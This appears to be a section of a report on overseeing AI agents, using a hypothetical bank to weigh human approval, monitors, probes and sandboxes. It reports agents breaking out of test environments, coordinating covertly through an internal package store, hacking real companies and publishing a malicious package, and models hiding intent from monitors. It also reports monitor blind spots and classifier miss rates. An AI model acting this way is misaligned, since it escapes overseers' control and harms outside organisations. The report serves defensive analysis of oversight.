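A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no damage.

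The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that blocks calls it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

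Human approval would also have added very little to the classifier. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The 13.6 percent figure may not apply generally. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result as it made the classifier the default for most subscribers. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, but knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over a session compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because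 a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

If the bank's reviewers also caught only 13.6 percent of harmful calls, and the escalation rule sent them all 10 each day, they would stop one or two a day. With 20 people on duty, the bank would spend about $14,000 on staffing for each harmful call stopped. Full-time reviewers might do much better than a programmer who wants to get on with the task.

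Evidence from real work points in the same direction, though it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the classifier. An AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

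Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of single permission prompts, and suggests that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is poor evidence of that, because most commands are harmless. A perfect reviewer who saw a random sample of the bank's calls would approve 99.99 percent of them. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, though some of those plans may be unwanted rather than dangerous. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with decisions about the overall direction of the work than with decisions about single commands.

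### How users avoid the prompts

Many users avoid approval prompts by writing allow-rules, which let certain shell commands run without approval. (A shell is a text interface for running programs.) Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent to allowing any command because interpreters can run almost any code. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

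Although the approval gate was available throughout the product, about 62 percent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

The bank can prevent its clerks from writing such rules, but it will find it harder to stop its managers from exempting more calls from review, which would shorten a 17-minute queue just as effectively.

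### Why overseers get worse, and what might help

Approval fatigue occurs when people stop paying attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes it in a larger argument that current agent design damages the abilities oversight requires, or in the paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper traces this idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which observed that the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation, so they are least ready to intervene when it matters most.

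An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than its user can read them, and the user is also trying to get a job done, so the user starts approving quickly. Over months, the user gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes worse at spotting errors in it. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, they may reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next version harder to oversee.

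The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about attention, but a single session cannot show a lasting loss of skill. For evidence of that loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other uses of automation and AI, along with developers' accounts of their own experience. They present the training loop as a possibility and do not claim that anyone has observed it in a deployed agent.

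In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people cannot learn. So far, many Claude Code users have responded to the prompts by switching them off. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools will not solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no interface can eliminate reviewer fatigue.

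They also propose a long list of remedies. Several would suit the bank, at quite different costs.

Reviewers can make fewer, larger decisions if the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows them everything at once. One five-minute review of each application before activation would take 167 hours a day, half the time of the original gate, and would cover every application. It would come too late to stop an email to the wrong customer, so some calls would still need their own gate. Reviews may also take longer than five minutes. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) warns that long AI outputs need deeper inspection, although its evidence comes from eight sources, mostly practitioners' posts.

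**Plan-level review.** Approving a plan before work starts is quicker still, but the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The bank would need software to compare each call with the approved plan.

**Rotation.** Reviewers can spend part of their time opening accounts without the agent, which gives them a rest from approvals and keeps their skills up. If they spend a tenth of their hours this way, the bank needs about two more reviewers, though they also open some accounts in that time.

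**Planted test cases.** A bank reviewer handles about 180 requests a shift. Even if the escalation rule sends every harmful call to review, only one request in a thousand is harmful, so a reviewer sees one every five or six shifts. Planting one fake harmful request in every 200 would give each reviewer roughly one per shift, for less than $100 a day in extra reviewing time. It is harder to write convincing fakes and make sure that an approved one never opens an account. From a month of results, managers could identify a reviewer who catches one fake in seven, but could not reliably tell one who catches 80 percent from one who catches 90 percent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

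Planted cases would also ease the legal difficulty of proving automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's duty on automation bias falls on providers, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff. The bias is also hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been. With a planted case, the bank knows the right answer in advance. The Spanish regulator's "forced error" mode uses the same idea, but only in test environments.

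### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles show how few people a company may need when the machine makes nearly all the decisions and only occasionally requests help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or about one worker for every 43 vehicles. The workers respond to requests for information from the cars but do not watch them continuously, and a car can reject their advice.

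Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so having 70 people on duty around the clock works out to at most about 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. Under the bank's original gate, staff spend 10 minutes reviewing each application. The bank could approach Waymo's ratio only if its agent needed help as rarely as Waymo's cars do and reliably asked for it when needed.

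Regulators can also set the ratio of operators to vehicles. The Human Progress commentary *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports second-hand that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule. At one operator for every three vehicles, a fleet of 3,000 would need about 1,000 operators on duty.

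Companies also differ in what remote staff may do. Waymo told the senator that it had never used remote driving on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but this had happened only in training. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

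All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, was not among them. Waymo reports that a signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and its US staff, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. Its post omits how long a car waits for an answer and how long each request takes. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 people are more than enough or barely enough.

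Motional's experience suggests that better software can remove some of the need for human help. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, improvements to the driving software had cut that share to about 6 percent. These shares do not show how far the total number of interactions fell. The bank could likewise study its own approvals to find kinds of request that better software would make unnecessary.

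Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Every company assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case the car's own check before acting on the advice, equivalent to the fifth step in the bank's approval gate, did not catch the mistake.

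## The accuracy, delay and coverage of automated monitors

A monitor is far cheaper than the bank's reviewers and checks the last call of a night shift as thoroughly as the first, which makes it tempting to replace most of them. But a monitor can check the wrong material or return its result too late, and it cannot check any part of the system it is not connected to.

### What a monitor can read

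Monitors draw evidence from the agent's actions, its outputs, its chain of thought, and its model's internal activations.

Actions are the agent's tool calls. They are solid evidence because they are what affects the bank's customers, but they often lack context. A call that emails document 7731 to an address looks the same whether or not the address belongs to the right applicant. Outputs are the texts the agent writes for other people. A monitor that reads them can catch a misleading email but will miss a database change that the agent never mentions.

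The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that read another model's reasoning and detected it subverting tests in coding tasks and deceiving users. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts in training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. A provider that wants to keep this kind of monitor therefore has to avoid penalising the thoughts it detects, and OpenAI now aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning text. Even then, the text may not accurately describe what the model is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, in which a model's reasoning did not accurately reflect its motivations or goals.

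Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. A small classifier called a probe uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the text concerns a cyberattack. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. However, a bank that uses a model over the internet normally receives only text, so the model's provider would have to build the probe.

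These monitors help little if an applicant submits a forged passport and the agent fails to notice. The tool calls look normal, the welcome email is polite, and the reasoning text contains no hint of suspicion. A probe would help only if somebody had trained it on forged passports. The monitors are better at catching an agent that does something it shouldn't than one that makes an honest mistake about a document. To catch such mistakes, the bank needs another check of the document itself.

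### Before the call or after it

A monitor that checks each call before it runs makes the agent wait for the result. If each check takes two seconds, checking the 50 calls in an application adds 100 seconds to a half-hour job, a delay few applicants will notice. The bank must also decide whether calls can go ahead when the monitor breaks down. In a one-hour outage, it can either hold up about 83 applications or let about 4,200 calls through unchecked.

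A monitor that reads calls after they run causes no delay, and it can use later calls to judge earlier ones. For example, an agent that looks up a stranger's address may have a good reason that becomes clear five calls later. But any harm continues until somebody responds. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. If the faulty update described earlier ran for two hours at the bank, more than 400 harmful calls would go through.

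The bank can have the monitor check only the hard-to-reverse calls beforehand and read the rest afterwards. If 5 of the 50 calls in an application are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or activating an account, checking them beforehand adds only 10 seconds. Somebody has to sort the calls correctly, though. Activating an account can be mistaken for a reversible call because the bank can close the account later, but by then it may have received and passed on stolen money.

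### A cheap check before an expensive one

A careful monitor is expensive because it uses a large language model to reason about each call. One way to cut the bill is to put a cheaper check in front of it. The cheap check reads every call at a cost of c1 and passes a share f of them to the careful check, which costs c2 per call:

average cost per call = c1 + f × c2

Suppose the careful check costs a fifth of a cent, the price assumed for the bank's monitor so far, and the cheap one costs a twentieth of that. For 100,000 calls a day, the bill depends on the flagged share like this:

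| Share of calls that the cheap check flags | Cheap check | Careful check | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $2 | $12 |
| 8.5% | $10 | $17 | $27 |
| 25% | $10 | $50 | $60 |
| 95% | $10 | $190 | $200 |

Running the careful check on every call would also cost $200 a day, so at these prices even a very crude first check pays for itself. Making the first check highly selective adds less. Once it flags fewer than 5 percent of calls, it accounts for most of the total cost, and flagging fewer still saves only a few dollars.

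The same formula gives the average delay. If the quick first check takes 0.3 seconds, the thorough second check takes 4 seconds, and 8.5 percent of calls go to the second check, the checks add about 32 seconds to an application with 50 calls. Using only the thorough check would add 200 seconds.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations in real time, originally added about 23 percent to the computing needed to run the model. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut this to about 1 percent by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the small share that the check flags. If that analysis still takes as much computing per use as the original classifier, it can run on at most about 4 percent of traffic, because 4 percent of 23 percent is already nearly 1 percent.

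The saving has a price in accuracy. A two-stage monitor blocks a call only if both checks flag it, so the second check can remove false alarms but cannot recover a harmful call that the first one let through. If the first check misses a share m1 of harmful calls, and the second misses a share m2 of those that reach it, together they miss:

m1 + (1 − m1) × m2

If the second check reviews only what the first one flags, two checks with miss rates of 5 and 10 percent together miss 14.5 percent, which is worse than either alone. Developers therefore tune the first check to flag far too much and use the second to remove the false alarms.

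### Claude Code's auto mode

The Claude Code classifier that did better than the human testers is a monitor of this type. Anthropic released it in March 2026 as part of "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of calls and says that only the third reaches the classifier.

Calls in the first tier run immediately. They include calls to tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and calls that match the user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode suspends the broad allow-rules it recognises, such as those that allow any shell command or Python, because they would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier. The second tier covers edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests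 and work that the agent delegates to another agent.

The first two tiers save more than the two-stage arrangement does, because the calls in them cost nothing to check. The bank could also exempt read-only calls, but it would have to choose them more carefully than a programmer would, because looking up the wrong customer's records may be a privacy breach even though it changes nothing in the database.

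The classifier is itself a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the agent's own text and the results that tools return. The agent's text might contain a persuasive but wrong justification for a command, and tool results are where hostile instructions from a web page would arrive. (A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.)

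Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Using tool calls alone gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

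The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons before it answers. Because the material is identical, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation, which lowers c2. Anthropic measured the error rates on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, on 52 real cases of "overeager" actions (a small set, because such cases are rare), and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders:

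| | Harmless calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95 percent of the harmless calls that the first stage flags. It also clears about 11 percent of the overeager actions, which raises the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent. The classifier missed a smaller share of the planted commands in the tester study, but those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

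In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that avoided causing too many other errors.

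At these rates, the first stage alone would block about 8,500 of the bank's harmless calls each day and catch 9 of the 10 harmful ones. Adding the second stage would reduce false blocks to about 400 a day, but the bank would catch about 8 harmful calls instead of 9. If staff spent three minutes on every block, the second stage would save them about 405 hours a day, although only about 2 percent of the remaining blocks would be of harmful calls.

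Auto mode avoids most of that staff time by returning the refusal to the agent, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and prompts the user, or ends the program if there is no user. A false block therefore usually leads to one retry. At the bank, about 18 percent of harmless applications would run into at least one false block if the errors were independent. The bank would need to count refusals separately for each application, because if it treated the agent's whole day as one session, false blocks alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 calls, or a little over an hour.

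These rates are for coding and would probably differ at a bank. The classifier mainly decides whether the user authorised an action, but the bank's agent exchanges messages with applicants, who have no authority to waive an identity check. Auto mode lets an organisation define which systems it trusts, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The bank could therefore add its own rules, but it would then have to measure the error rates again.

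Stripping out tool results would be a bigger problem. At the bank, the passport scan and the database records are tool results, so the classifier would not receive the evidence that a passport was forged or that a document belonged to someone else. Tool results are left out to protect the classifier from hostile text, and putting them back would expose it to such text in applicants' documents. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

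### Getting probes out of the laboratory

A probe can do the first check instead of a language model, and it uses even less compute. For years, though, probes were mainly a research tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes what Google DeepMind had to fix before probes were good enough to use with Gemini, Google's family of models.

The main difficulty was long inputs. A deployed probe has to handle them because people give models whole reports and code libraries to read, but training probes on such inputs was hard even with Google's infrastructure. A probe that works on short texts could fail on long ones. For example, one existing design averages its evidence over the whole input. If 50 words of a 500-word text ask for attack code, they make up a tenth of the average, but in a 50,000-word text they make up only a thousandth, and the harmless remainder can outweigh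 them. The team developed a new family of probes, called MultiMax, that were more accurate on long inputs than existing designs, including the averaging one.

Another problem was that probes varied a great deal in quality even when they differed only in their random starting settings. The team therefore trained many probes and kept those that did best on a separate set of examples. The selected probes also did better on a further test set that had not been used to choose them. Training many copies is practical for probes because they are small, but not for large language models.

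The best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on two much larger systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at a fraction of the cost. These probes also outperformed a classifier built on the smaller Flash Lite. Google DeepMind has since used these findings to deploy probes against attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks.

The bank would need a different probe, because its problem is harmful calls by its own agent. Training it requires examples, and the agent makes only 10 harmful calls a day. Even if staff found every one, collecting a thousand would take over three months. The provider might pool examples from many customers, if banks were willing to share records of their mistakes.

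### What OpenAI's monitors covered

A monitor's miss rate applies only to the calls it receives. Suppose a bank's monitor reads 99.9 percent of an agent's daytime calls but none of those in the overnight batch job, which make up a tenth of the total. It then covers about 90 percent of all calls. If the monitor misses 17 percent of the harmful calls it reads, and harmful calls are spread evenly, it will catch 7 or 8 of every 10 harmful calls. If half of them occur in the batch job, it will catch about 4 of every 10.

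In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups. The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, read everything that the coding agents saw and did, including their reasoning. OpenAI sent severe cases for human review within 30 minutes.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains their findings. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more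 than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

No chain-of-thought monitor was running on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Before the incident, the company had monitored many of its most advanced training runs and "a significant majority" of its internal coding agents' work. "A significant majority" is vaguer than 99.9 percent, but neither figure would have revealed the gap, because a cybersecurity test does not count as coding traffic.

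OpenAI had deliberately run the tests with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to leave out a monitor that blocks dangerous actions, since blocking them would lower the score, but a poor reason to leave out one that only reads and raises an alarm. An alarm would affect the score only if somebody stopped the test, and by then the score would matter less than whatever had caused the alarm.

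OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how staff eventually discovered that the agents had been using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as an improvised message board and a route to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp the significance of the board |
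| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of Artifactory | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

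The alert of 19 July came eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. It came from conventional security software that monitors networks and accounts, not from monitoring of the agents' reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several of the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

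Of the alerts, the one on 27 June counts most strongly against trying to solve the problem with more monitors. The tool worked, and staff identified the right test and knew that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but they let the test continue. A better monitor might have shown them more clearly what was happening, but someone would still have had to decide to stop the test.

### Would better coverage have worked?

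OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often discussed in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident. It used what it had learned to make its monitor better at detecting these types of behaviour for its reviews after the event, and it doesn't specify how much the claim depends on those improvements.

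Nobody outside the company has checked the claim either. The joint review did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's planned remedies, according to its summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one agent's record is different from raising useful alarms across millions of records. That seems too strong, since nobody had switched the monitor on for these tests, but the point about scale is sound. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If 30,000 of them had behaved properly and the monitor had wrongly flagged 1 percent, staff would have had 300 false alarms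 to investigate. At half an hour each, these would have taken 150 hours and delayed work on the real alarms mixed in with them.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it costs

After the attack, OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of Astra, its next and more capable system, the rule covers every use that involves tools. The long-term goal is to cover all workloads in which a model has access to tools. Coverage now depends on the model's capabilities, so new types of test fall under the rule without being added to a list. Somebody still has to make sure that each workload is connected to the monitoring system.

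OpenAI's extended monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, though the overhead varies between workloads. That is about twenty times the relative overhead of Anthropic's improved constitutional classifiers, which check outputs for policy violations, while OpenAI's system reads long stretches of reasoning and action. OpenAI also calls its system "multistage", so having several stages does not guarantee an overhead of 1 percent. A company that spent $10 million on computing for agents would pay $2 million for monitoring at OpenAI's rate and $100,000 at Anthropic's. The bank should find out which rate is closer to its case before it sets a budget.

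Reading the records after an incident is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI model access, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse the messages and some 1,300 agent records and to run experiments. They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The new response times allow up to an hour between detecting a severe problem and pausing the activity. OpenAI's technical report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. In the Hugging Face attack, more than 11 hours separated the first theft of secrets from the first commands that agents ran on the company's servers, so a pause within an hour would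 have been soon enough to prevent much of the damage. At the bank, the faulty update would let through about 200 harmful calls in an hour.

OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation if staff do not respond quickly. That would not have helped on 27 June, when staff responded but let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule about false alarms might have helped, because it requires a pause after a severe alert unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. The rule needs hardly any extra computing, but it will cause needless pauses. How many depends on the monitor's false positive rate, which OpenAI has not published.

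## Limits on what the system can do

Monitors and reviewers both have to recognise harmful calls. The bank can avoid part of that work by making some harmful calls impossible, a technique engineers call confinement. A second technique, runtime assurance, lets a complex system run until it nears the edge of a safe region, then hands control to a simpler system. Both techniques are older than today's AI agents.

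### How confinement works

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running programs. A program must go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and the operating system can check the request against a list and refuse it. The check usually takes far less than a thousandth of a second, and the result does not depend on why the agent made the request.

Narrow permissions apply the same idea inside other systems. For each application, the bank's customer database could issue a temporary password that opens only that applicant's records. An agent working on one application then can't send out another customer's documents, because it can't read them. It could still send the right documents to the wrong address, unless the email tool takes the address from the application form and doesn't let the agent change it. Network rules list the outside addresses that the agent's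 computer may contact, and a gateway blocks all other traffic.

Limits on what an AI system can do draw on established computer security methods. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its job requires. The Claude Code sandbox described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) lets the agent change files only in its working folder and reach the internet only through a proxy, an intermediary program that controls which connections go through. Anthropic built these limits on existing isolation tools for Linux and macOS. They also apply to any program the agent starts, so it cannot get around them by writing and running a script.

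Confinement can also save reviewers' time, because people do not need to approve commands that can do no damage. Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* reports that permission prompts fell by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal testing. The bank should not expect a cut of that size, which would reduce its 333 hours of daily reviews to 53, because its reviewers mostly look at things like passports, and a sandbox does not help with those.

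Even an old technique such as sandboxing can need new engineering. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses existing tools on macOS and Linux to restrict writing to folders the user has approved and to block outgoing network access by default. Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, according to *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen), so users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let the agent do anything.

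OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex because the isolation mechanisms in Windows did not fully meet the needs of a coding agent (InfoQ, *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents*, 2026). The sandbox combines restricted access tokens, synthetic security identities, dedicated user accounts and firewall rules (Vaughan, *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, 2026). Sandboxing Codex was already feasible, but it covered only two other operating systems until OpenAI did this work for Windows.

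### Why the effort goes into exceptions

Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

Suppose the bank spends $20,000 building a sandbox and connects its agent to one new service a month. For each service, an engineer needs 20 hours, at a hypothetical $100 an hour, to find out which addresses and permissions it requires, test them and get them approved. That comes to $72,000 over three years, more than three times the cost of the build. An engineer with a deadline will be tempted to give the agent access to the whole network instead, because that would take five minutes and every future service would work straight away.

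The exceptions also accumulate. Fifty services with one network rule and one permission each have 100 settings in total. If each setting has a 1 percent chance of being too permissive, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is too permissive is 63 percent.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had this kind of problem in 2026, when one of its models acted outside the bounds of a cybersecurity test because the list of what it was allowed to do or reach was too broad, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Even a deliberate exception leaves an opening. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths were among those that led Anthropic to revise its designs. The bank's agent has to send email, so anything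 it can read can leave the bank in an email.

### Test environments left open to the internet

In 2026, a mistake by the contractor Irregular affected four of the largest AI developers. Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which developers test how well their models can carry out cyberattacks on fictional companies. In some of these tests, the connection to the real internet was open, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to break into real organisations.

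Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. In the most serious, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

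OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July. Willison quotes a statement in which Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's model, Gemini, entered the systems of three companies in May, once by guessing a password. Google says that the model stopped in all three cases. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought the incidents worth disclosing because they did the companies no harm. Irregular's own account gives no total, as The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out, so there is no complete public count.

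The models at Irregular did not have to break out because somebody had left a connection open, and a stronger sandbox would have made no difference if that connection had still been open. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape". In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out.

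Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* helps explain why such a mistake is easy to make. Some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, often with different settings. It checks that its fictional company names are not in use, but it missed a little-known domain. Someone can also register a name after the check, so Irregular now wants to recheck each test before every run.

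Reading a sample of the records would probably not have revealed the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so someone reading 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment before the first run should have exposed the open connection in seconds.

Looking for the damage afterwards took far more work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search missed some records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

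Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly. Both explanations can be true, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

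The PyPI case illustrates an advantage of confinement over monitoring. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor on the records, it missed that case because the model's reasoning misled it into treating everything as simulated. A disconnected network cable blocks traffic regardless of the model's reasoning.

### What the repairs cost

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that internal tests of unreleased models resumed after a brief pause and external ones resumed under new rules. It also reports that higher-risk training environments were paused for several weeks, and that some were still paused on 31 August, pending human review or a better monitor.

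The company conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now commit to the following practices, among others:

- They run cyber tests with no internet access by default, allow only a connection to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
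- They have the model under test try to escape from the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
- They check that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other ways round an impossible one.
- They phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and avoid claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

These rules give less protection when a tester deliberately gives the model internet access. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had given it access. Anthropic now works with the evaluators on such tests to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits.

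OpenAI also paused work after the Hugging Face attack. It required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and reported that "a significant number of workloads" remained paused until staff had moved them to the new standard. Neither company has given a figure for what its pauses cost.

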